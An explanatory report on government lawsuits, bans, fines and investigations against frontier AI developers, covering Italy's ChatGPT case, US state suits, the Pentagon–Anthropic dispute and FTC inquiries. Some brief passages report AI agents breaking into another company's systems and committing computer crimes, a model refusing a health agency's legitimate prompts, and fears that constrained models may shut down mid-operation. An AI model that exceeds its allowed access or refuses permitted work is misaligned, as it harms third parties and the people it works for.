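# Government legal action against frontier AI developers, and why it has been rare

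## What counts as government action against an AI developer, and the record in outline

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have taken legal action against such companies since March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Such actions were rare over the next three years, and no US state sued OpenAI until June 2026.

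Florida was the first to sue OpenAI. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against the company, the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). (An attorney general is the chief law officer of a US state or Canadian province and can sue on its behalf.) British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more US states sued in October, and California and Oregon in November, bringing the total to at least eleven states and one province. None of these suits has come to trial, so their claims are still allegations.

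### From a letter to a prosecution

News reports use "action" for steps that differ a great deal in what they demand of a government and in what they establish. In rough order of force:

| Step | What the public body needs | What the step establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | A concern | Nothing; the company may ignore it |
| Information demand, such as a subpoena | Legal authority, and questions relevant to a lawful inquiry | Nothing about wrongdoing; the company must answer or contest the demand |
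| Investigation | A suspicion, or in some systems only a mandate to look | Nothing until it ends, and it may end without action |
| Order or ban | A specific legal power; for an urgent order, a provisional view that the company is breaking the law | A breach in the regulator's view, sometimes only provisionally |
| Fine | A completed finding, after the company has had its say | A breach, unless a court annuls the fine |
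| Civil suit | Enough facts to state a legal claim | Nothing on filing; to win, the government must usually show that its claim is more likely true than not |
| Prosecution | Evidence of a crime, usually including a guilty state of mind | Nothing on charge; a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt |

The order and the steps below it are binding, and these are enforcement actions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US federal consumer-protection law and shares enforcement of competition law, has its own version of the subpoena, called a civil investigative demand. Companies often have to hand over many documents in response, but receiving a demand is not evidence of guilt.

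Real cases can take these steps out of order. Italy began with a ban and then fined OpenAI, and a court later annulled the fine. An American attorney general generally cannot fine a company and has to sue and ask a judge for civil penalties, which are sums a company pays to the state for breaking a law. Courts often count these penalties per violation. This difference in powers partly explains why Italy's part of the record consists of a ban and a fine, and the American states' part consists of lawsuits. It also means that the dollar figure in an American announcement is a demand. The Oregon Department of Justice put its legal action at $2.035 billion in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), when no court had awarded anything.

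### The legal grounds

Governments have mostly relied on laws that predate ChatGPT. They have repeatedly used six legal grounds, which differ in whether the government must show that a particular person was harmed. That difference matters a good deal in practice. The details vary by state and country.

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertises a chatbot as tested for children and has run no such tests, a state can sue over the advertisement alone. It does not normally have to show that a parent believed the claim or that a child was injured. Deception is the main ground of the October suits. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the central charge they share is that OpenAI publicly marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding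 up its safety testing. Accounts of injured users make up much of the complaints, and on this ground they serve as evidence that the safety claim was false.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that left children's chat logs on an open server could be liable for an unfair practice even if it had never promised anyone security. The government has to show injury, or in many places only likely injury, to consumers as a group, but it does not have to name a victim.

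Product liability is a maker's responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or missing warnings. A typical case is a heater that catches fire because it has no cut-out switch. Somebody must ordinarily have suffered an injury or a loss, and the claimant must show that the defect caused it. Injured people therefore bring these claims more often than states do, though Florida has tried one over ChatGPT.

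Negligence also requires actual harm. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The harm may be a loss to the government itself, such as the cost of an emergency response. Negligence would be easy to prove if a developer saw an alert that its software was deleting a hospital's records and left the software running. Duty is often the hardest element to prove. For example, British Columbia's complaint that OpenAI should have warned the police about a user depends on whether the company owed anyone such a warning.

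Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, which a government can ask a court to end. If a factory pollutes a town's river, the attorney general does not have to find a resident who fell ill, and a court may step in while the damage is still only a threat. California sued OpenAI on this ground in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agent had broken into another company's systems. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The possibility of future harm would do little to support a product-liability claim.

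A data-protection breach is a failure to follow the rules on collecting and using personal information. A company commits one if it trains a model on people's forum posts without a lawful basis and without telling them. Under the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, the regulator must prove the breach but need not prove any resulting harm, though harm can raise the fine. US states have their own privacy statutes, and Montana's suit against OpenAI includes claims under one, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

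A government can act on four of the six grounds without identifying a victim, and most of the actions so far rest on those four. On these grounds, the state does not have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest thing to prove about a chatbot.

### Why general-purpose models fit these grounds badly

Courts developed these grounds around things with a known purpose, such as heaters, and an engineer can say how a good heater behaves. The developer of a general-purpose model does not choose what people do with it, so the complaints vary widely. The October suits, in Bernard and Hendrix's account, concern suicide and violence, medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, and "rogue" agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only answering questions) that commit computer crimes. It is hard to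 name one defect that covers all of these. The same breadth complicates an unfairness claim, because the court has to weigh the injuries against the benefits of every use that hundreds of millions of people make of the product. It also creates a problem under data-protection law, because a company is supposed to say why it collects personal data, and "for anything a user might ask" hardly specifies a purpose.

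The same question can also get different replies, and the company may have replaced the model before an investigator tests it. A state that relies on a transcript therefore has to show that the reply was typical, or at least foreseeable. OpenAI made a related point in its response to the October suits, saying that "no system can be perfect". That has some force as a defence to a defect claim, because a small rate of bad answers does not by itself prove bad design. It is weaker against a deception claim if the company told parents, without qualification, that the product was safe.

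Several companies may also stand between a model and an injury. One firm may train the model, another host it, and a third build an application on it, which a customer then sets up. The military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model, is an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the Pentagon reached Claude through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model and could not technically enforce its own usage policy there. When the commercial version refused some of a civilian health agency's prompts, Anthropic had to work through third-party partners and the government to fix the problem. If a model supplied this way injured someone, a negligence claimant would first have to establish who could have prevented the injury.

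These difficulties vary in degree, and some cases largely avoid them. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models, runs the service and advertises it, so the chain is about as short as it can be. Variable outputs are least of a problem for deception claims, because those concern what the company told the public. Governments also sometimes allege that the developer chose the use. Virginia alleges that the companies behind the chatbot Grok marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, called weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). If Virginia can prove its allegation, the companies will find it harder to blame users for choosing that use.

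### The actions so far

The table lists the main known actions by date. "Pending" means a government has filed suit but there has been no final judgment.

| Date | Public body | Company | Ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 onwards | Italy's data-protection authority | OpenAI | Data-protection breach | Ban ended in April 2023; a court annulled the later fine |
| July 2023 onwards | US Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI, later others | Possible deceptive or unfair practices | Investigation |
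| October 2025 | Australia's competition and consumer regulator | Microsoft | Pricing: misleading subscribers about the cost of plans with an AI assistant | Suit in federal court |
| December 2025 | Italy's competition authority; European Commission | Meta | Competition: shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp | Interim order in Italy; EU investigation |
| January 2026 onwards | Regulators in several countries | X and xAI | Grok's sexualised images | Investigations; two US states have since sued |
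| February–March 2026 | US Department of Defense | Anthropic | National-security procurement law | Upheld under one statute, struck down under another |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair practice, product liability | Pending |
| September 2026 | British Columbia | OpenAI | Failure to warn the police | Pending |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Deceptive and unfair practice; some privacy claims | Pending in eight state courts |
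| 16 November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Public nuisance, deceptive practice | Pending |
| 17 November 2026 | Oregon | OpenAI | Endangering children and misleading parents | Pending |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon, separately | SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI | Consumer protection, over Grok's images | Pending |

Four of the suits were filed within eight days in November 2026, two of them by Oregon. Its suit of 17 November accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents. The state announced it together with a wider "Keeping Kids Safe" programme, so more cases may follow. Six days later Oregon and Virginia filed separate but similar suits over Grok, under their consumer-protection statutes, against several of Elon Musk's companies. These include SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, and its AI subsidiary SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI argued, in effect,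 that users chose the harmful use. It said that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted.

The competition and pricing cases belong in the record but differ somewhat from the rest. Australia's regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept a more expensive plan with its Copilot assistant or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep their old plan at the old price. The Italian and EU cases concern Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which kept other companies' chatbots off the service. Both disputes allege familiar commercial harms, financial loss to customers in one and restricted market access for rivals in the other, and a court could decide either without asking whether an AI model is safe. Regulators have long experience with such cases and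 established tests for them.

### Private suits, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Private lawsuits against AI developers far outnumber government ones, and the two are easy to confuse because they often concern the same conduct. Bernard and Hendrix count five new private complaints against OpenAI in the week of the October filings, none of which is government action. Four came from individuals who say its products harmed them. Their lawyers include the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, which had already brought a dozen others. The fifth was a proposed class action for a mother and her two children over the collection of children's data, which the eight states also challenge. A private plaintiff has to prove a personal injury or loss and may settle on confidential terms. A state sues for the public and can seek penalties unrelated to any one person's loss, as well as a court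 order changing how the company treats everybody.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is plainly government action, and severe, but it arose from a dispute over what the military could use Claude for, not from harm to the public. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, saying Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either use. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

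Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, and the formal designation followed in early March. According to the Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, such a designation lets the government restrict a company's access to defence contracts, or exclude it altogether, because of vulnerabilities to threats such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. It lost in one and won in the other.

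Anthropic's win came first, on 27 August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the statutes, together with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had also backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models in use on national-security systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust the company. Lin also pointed out that, days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic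 as essential to national security. Under the order, the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after its refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. In April, the same court had declined to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict.

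The two rulings can formally coexist because they concern different statutes, but they reach opposite conclusions about retaliation in the same dispute. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon purchases that the second statute covers, while the broader bans are void. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, so the evidence is suggestive but limited.

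## Italy's ban and fine on ChatGPT, and the fine's annulment

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the ban, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that Ireland's regulator had had jurisdiction over the case since February 2024, when that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU.

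### The bug and the ban

For about nine hours on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. The same bug exposed the names, email addresses, and last four card digits and expiry dates of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, the bug affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those hours, and 440 of the people whose data may have been exposed were in Italy.

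That breach was small, and the Garante eventually rated its gravity as low. But press reports about it prompted the authority to look at ChatGPT, and it found larger problems. OpenAI was not properly telling people what it did with their data, whether they used ChatGPT or just had personal information on the web. It had not named a legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people. Although the minimum age was 13, nothing stopped younger children from signing up.

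On 30 March, ten days after the bug, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy.

### Nine conditions for coming back

OpenAI moved quickly. Its leaders met the authority's board on 5 April, and over the next two days the company wrote to offer its cooperation and ask for an end to the ban, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). In that order the Garante suspended the ban on nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them:

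- publish a notice explaining, to users and non-users alike, how it trained its models on personal data;
- show users that notice before they registered;
- let non-users object to the use of their data for training;
- let users object too, if it relied on its own "legitimate interest" for training;
- offer people a way to correct false information about themselves, or to have it deleted where correction was technically impossible;
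- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask every user's age.

Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data. It lets a company use the data without asking permission if it has a good enough reason and people's rights do not outweigh that reason. Developers favour it for training because they cannot practically ask everyone who has appeared on a web page for consent.

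Under the other two conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run a non-promotional publicity campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. It also had until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification, to be in use by the end of September.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* highlighted a more visible privacy policy and a new form that EU citizens could use to keep their data out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth. The sign-up page blocked anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that they had a parent's consent.

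Some of OpenAI's measures were weak. Children could pass the age check by typing a false date of birth. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and that people could send in requests in the meantime. It later explained that where it could not correct an error, it would block the person's details from ChatGPT's answers. That autumn it introduced stronger age checks, but only for users in Italy. It hired a verification company, Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, scan an identity document or check a credit card. Yoti passed on only the result and a session number.

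For the publicity campaign, OpenAI pointed on 15 May to a newspaper interview with Mira Murati, its chief technology officer; paid notices in two national dailies; a web page; and a proposed joint video with the Garante. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand, as the order required, and three days later the authority wrote back to express "strong opposition". OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio, but in June the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people. The dispute over the campaign later accounted for more than a third of the fine.

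### Decision No. 755

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, heard OpenAI in April and adopted decision No. 755 on 2 November. It found five breaches, judging OpenAI's conduct mostly as it stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the ban.

| Alleged breach | GDPR article | The Garante's finding | OpenAI's defence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported data breach | 33 | OpenAI did not notify Italy within 72 hours | It told Ireland's regulator in time and assumed that the others would hear | €320,000 |
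| No legal basis for training | 5(2) and 6 | OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a basis before launching ChatGPT | The GDPR did not yet apply to what was a research preview | €9 million, together with the next two |
| Poor transparency | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | The privacy policy was in English only, hard to find and vague about training, and it gave non-users no information | It had published more than 170 posts and papers about its work since 2016 | As above |
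| No age checks | 24 and 25(1) | OpenAI's own terms required parental permission for under-18s, but it checked nobody's age | No law required age verification, and ChatGPT was not aimed at children | As above |
| Campaign not carried out | 83(5)(e) | OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with the authority, and it was too limited to reach the public | It acted in good faith and had no marketing staff | €5.68 million |

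The Garante found that OpenAI had no proof of having settled on any legal basis for training by 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legitimate interest dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months later. The Garante did not hold that training a model on data from the web is unlawful. It also did not rule on whether legitimate interest can justify such training, which it regarded as a matter for Ireland. That question matters most to other developers, and the fine would not have settled it even if it had survived.

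In its defence, OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview without expecting a mass market, and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans "discovered" the service and used it. The Garante replied that whether the law applies depends on a company's decision to offer a service. OpenAI had put a free tool online worldwide, including in Europe, and its lawyers had started on the GDPR paperwork within six weeks. The authority considered it negligent to delay compliance until the product had succeeded. That seems right in principle, since otherwise a company could collect data freely until its product became popular.

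The sixth allegation was that ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). The Garante considered this breach ongoing, because OpenAI was continually adjusting its models, and sent the file to Ireland. It classed the other five breaches as finished and kept them. It said that most had been complete on launch day, and that the failure to report the bug was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out. The court case came to depend on whether the Garante could divide the breaches this way.

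The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's roughly $1.03 billion in worldwide revenue for 2023. The legal maximum for the gravest breaches is €20 million or 4% of revenue, whichever is higher. The Garante gave OpenAI credit for the changes it had made since the ban. Against OpenAI, it cited the company's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and the possibility that it had collected data on anyone in the country with information online. About 2% of the fine was for the bug that started the affair. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new publicity campaign, this time for six months and with every message approved in advance.

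OpenAI called the decision "unreasonable" and said it would appeal, according to The Star's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024). Some independent observers also thought the fine was high. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) compared it with the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass surveillance using people's biometric data. But it considered the findings against OpenAI difficult to contest.

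### How the Court of Rome reasoned

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, and confirmed that the appeal had automatically suspended the publicity order. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the entire decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante was the wrong authority. The court based its reasoning on the GDPR's one-stop shop (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

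By default, each national authority enforces the GDPR on its own territory (Article 55). Article 56 makes an exception for companies that have an establishment in the EU and whose data processing affects people in several member states. The regulator in the country of the company's main or only establishment then leads the case, and the company deals with that regulator alone. Under Article 60, the lead regulator must cooperate with its counterparts elsewhere. This is meant to replace up to 27 parallel cases with one. If a company has no EU establishment, any national authority can pursue it.

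OpenAI was in that exposed position when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, but PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that incorporation alone does not create an establishment under the GDPR, which has to carry on real activity through stable arrangements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's single establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its proceedings twenty days earlier and would not reach a decision for almost nine more months.

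The court accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully. But the GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment in the EU during a case, so the court turned to Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings the national authorities together. The opinion is not binding, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, a company that creates its main establishment in the EU during a case gains the benefit of the one-stop shop, and the case passes to the authority of the country where that establishment is, unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante had made no final decision by 15 February 2024, so the court held that it should have sent the file to Dublin immediately.

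The Garante replied that OpenAI had committed the breaches before it had an Irish establishment, by launching without a legal basis in 2022 and failing to report the bug in March 2023. It argued that a breach falls under the rules in force when the company commits it, so OpenAI's 2024 establishment in Dublin did not change who could punish these breaches. On this view, the one-stop shop could take over only breaches that were still continuing, which is why the Garante had sent Ireland the accuracy complaint and kept the rest. It read the opinion as supporting this division, because one paragraph describes the issues as arising mainly from continuing breaches.

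The court rejected this, first because the Board had written "mainly". The court took that word to mean that a change of establishment is more likely during a long-running breach, not that finished breaches follow a different rule.

A more practical objection was that lawyers can often dispute whether a breach has ended. If competence depended on that, nobody would know at the outset which authority was in charge, and a judge would have to examine the merits to settle a preliminary question. The same company could also face several authorities over related conduct. The court noted that this had happened here, since the Garante had kept part of the case and sent part to another authority.

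The court also rejected the argument based on the rule against retroactive law, saying that only the facts had changed and the law had stayed the same throughout. It added that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland after February 2024. This shows what the usual practice was, though those authorities could have been mistaken too.

Finally, the court found that the fine did not fall under any of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop shop. These exceptions cover cases that concern only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority declines. Under the exception for urgent measures, an authority can still in principle impose a temporary ban on a developer whose lead regulator is elsewhere. The court annulled the 2024 decision but not the 2023 ban.

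Nine grounds of appeal remain undecided, including when the GDPR began to apply to OpenAI, whether any of the five breaches took place, and whether the €15 million fine was too high. The court made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new.

### Whether Ireland can take the case

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) criticizes the judgment for explaining how Italy lost authority over the case without showing how Ireland could have gained it. The paper argues that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI's conduct ended before the company had an establishment in Ireland. If Ireland cannot act either, no authority can, and a company's launch period falls outside enforcement.

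Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek opened a subsidiary in one member state and obtained recognition a month before one of those authorities fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and end every other pending case. PPC Land says any foreign developer could repeat this sequence by launching first, putting up with the emergency measures, and then establishing itself in a friendly country before anyone reaches a final decision.

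Other lawyers see less of a problem. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The Board's opinion gives this view some support. It provides for the pending case to continue before the new lead authority, which would be strange if that authority had no power over past conduct. But the opinion is not law, and the Rome court did not rule on Ireland's powers. OpenAI could well contest them in Dublin, using the same dates the Garante relied on. The gap is therefore a real risk, but it is not yet certain. Christakis and Monga themselves describe the point as unsettled and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to resolve it.

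PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. No appeal has been reported, though one may have been filed. The Garante describes its removal of the decision from its website as temporary. A precedent might also encourage it to appeal. The Rome court had annulled the Garante's €26.5 million fine against the energy supplier Enel Energia on the ground that the authority had missed a 120-day deadline, and the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling, according to GALA's *Enel vs Garante case*. That case involved a different legal question, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's would be decided.

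Ireland's data protection authority had published no decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, two years after it became OpenAI's lead regulator. Its record does not suggest that one will come quickly. PPC Land cites a complaint about Meta, filed on the GDPR's first day in May 2018, that the authority refused to investigate until the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025.

### The other privacy regulators

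The data-protection authorities of Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened inquiries into ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce in April to coordinate them. The Polish inquiry followed a complaint by a security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, about invented biographical details. In Austria, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about accuracy a year later.

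The taskforce reported in May 2024 and gave only preliminary views. It observed that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply correct facts, but that users are likely to believe the answers anyway. It concluded that OpenAI should clearly warn users about unreliable output, and that such warnings would not excuse the company from the accuracy rule. In a footnote, the taskforce acknowledged that pending cases about continuing breaches should move to the new lead authority, which by then was Ireland's.

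None of the national inquiries had produced a published final decision on the launch period by March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, an official from another country announced shortly after the Italian fine that their decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared. The lack of decisions is probably due largely to the one-stop shop, because authorities that had sent their files to Dublin no longer had a case to decide.

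Ireland's regulator got results from two other companies in 2024, both of which already had their European base there. In June it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta went ahead with the training almost a year later, in May 2025, after adding clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to strip identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

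The action against X was more forceful. In August 2024 the Irish regulator made an urgent application to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X gave in within weeks, and the case ended in September with a permanent undertaking. The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, however, and in April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training on European posts. (The later investigations over Grok's sexualised images are a separate matter.)

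In January 2025, the Garante blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, as it had earlier done with OpenAI, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The block was still in force in March 2026. South Korea's privacy regulator took a softer approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app there. DeepSeek did so in February 2025 and restored downloads in April, after revising its privacy policy.

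South Korea also imposed the only fine over ChatGPT's early months that appears to stand. In July 2023, its Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report the March bug within 24 hours. The bug affected 687 people in the country. OpenAI is not known to have challenged the fine, which would have cost far more to contest than to pay.

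Japan's regulator only issued a warning, telling OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent and saying that it might take further action if it had more concerns. Canada's federal privacy commissioner, who has no power to impose fines, opened an investigation in April 2023, and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it in May.

### Changed products without a lasting fine

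This history can be read as a failure of enforcement. Regulators in a bloc of some 450 million people spent three years on ChatGPT's launch and reached one final decision, which a court annulled. This fits a wider pattern. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon, though it largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the rules. PPC Land reports an estimate by the firm Alliance Risk that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. That figure overstates the failures, because contested fines may still be upheld, but it does show how long a well-funded company can put off paying.

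The other reading is that pressure changed the products, and for ChatGPT the evidence is good. OpenAI told the Garante at its hearing that non-users had no way to object to training until the authority intervened. It committed to considering age verification only after the April 2023 order. These changes came within weeks or months, and a large share of them reached users outside Italy. The fine came nineteen months after the ban, for conduct that OpenAI had mostly changed by then.

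OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which led to Italy losing the case, was probably not a response to the ban. OpenAI told the Garante that it was already setting up the subsidiary when the bug occurred. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary may therefore overstate the effect of pressure when it also credits regulators with helping to get OpenAI and other AI companies to establish themselves in Europe.

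On balance, the second reading better explains what happened to users, though the first better explains what happened to the law. Italy's ban worked because OpenAI lost the Italian market until it complied, and wanted that market back. Blocking has not worked on DeepSeek, which had still not satisfied the Garante more than a year after its block. A negotiated change also binds only the company that agrees to it. The Board did issue an opinion on AI training in December 2024, at Ireland's request, which guides developers on when they can rely on legitimate interest. But neither the Garante nor the Court of Rome decided whether OpenAI could rely on it when training the models behind ChatGPT.

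## The US Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI developers

The FTC has been asking frontier developers for information since 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not sued any of them over a general-purpose model. In 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to make sure that its cases did not hold back AI, and the FTC cancelled an order against an AI writing tool. In 2026, however, the FTC opened a broad investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

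### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023, the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had put consumers at risk of harm, including harm to their reputations.

The questions covered most of OpenAI's business. The FTC asked where the company got its training data, how it tested models before release, and what it did when ChatGPT made false or disparaging statements about real people. It also asked for records of complaints, any research on how well users understood that answers might be wrong, and information about the March 2023 bug that had drawn Italy's attention to ChatGPT.

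Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about the leak and promised to cooperate. The FTC has never announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of the inquiry. That silence is hard to interpret, because the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without telling the public.

### Market studies and the companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from the risks of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they design and approve chatbot characters, how they test for harm before and after launch, and how they enforce their age limits.

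These orders were part of a market study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require written answers from companies even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In an investigation, the agency looks for violations by particular companies. The FTC's demands are binding in both cases. A study usually ends in a public report, though the FTC can also use what it learns to open a case.

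The FTC's studies can take years. The agency ordered social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Its study of AI investments was faster. In January 2024, the FTC asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. A year later, its staff warned that the deals could tie developers to one cloud provider and give the investors sensitive information about the developers. The report did not accuse anyone of a violation.

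The agency came closer to a chatbot case in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC said the chatbot posed risks to young users but did not publish the complaint. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, objected that the complaint misapplied the law and conflicted with free speech. Trump made Ferguson chair four days later.

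### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to ensure that none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for the agency's final orders to be reviewed, and for any that imposed such a burden to be changed or cancelled. The 2023 inquiry into OpenAI fell within the review, but the FTC has not said publicly what happened to that inquiry.

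The best-documented result concerns a much smaller company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with dozens of templates for emails, advertisements and other text. With the "Testimonial & Review" template, a customer could type a few words about a product and choose a tone, and the tool would write a review. It often added specific details that the customer had not supplied. Paying subscribers could generate unlimited reviews, and some had produced tens of thousands.

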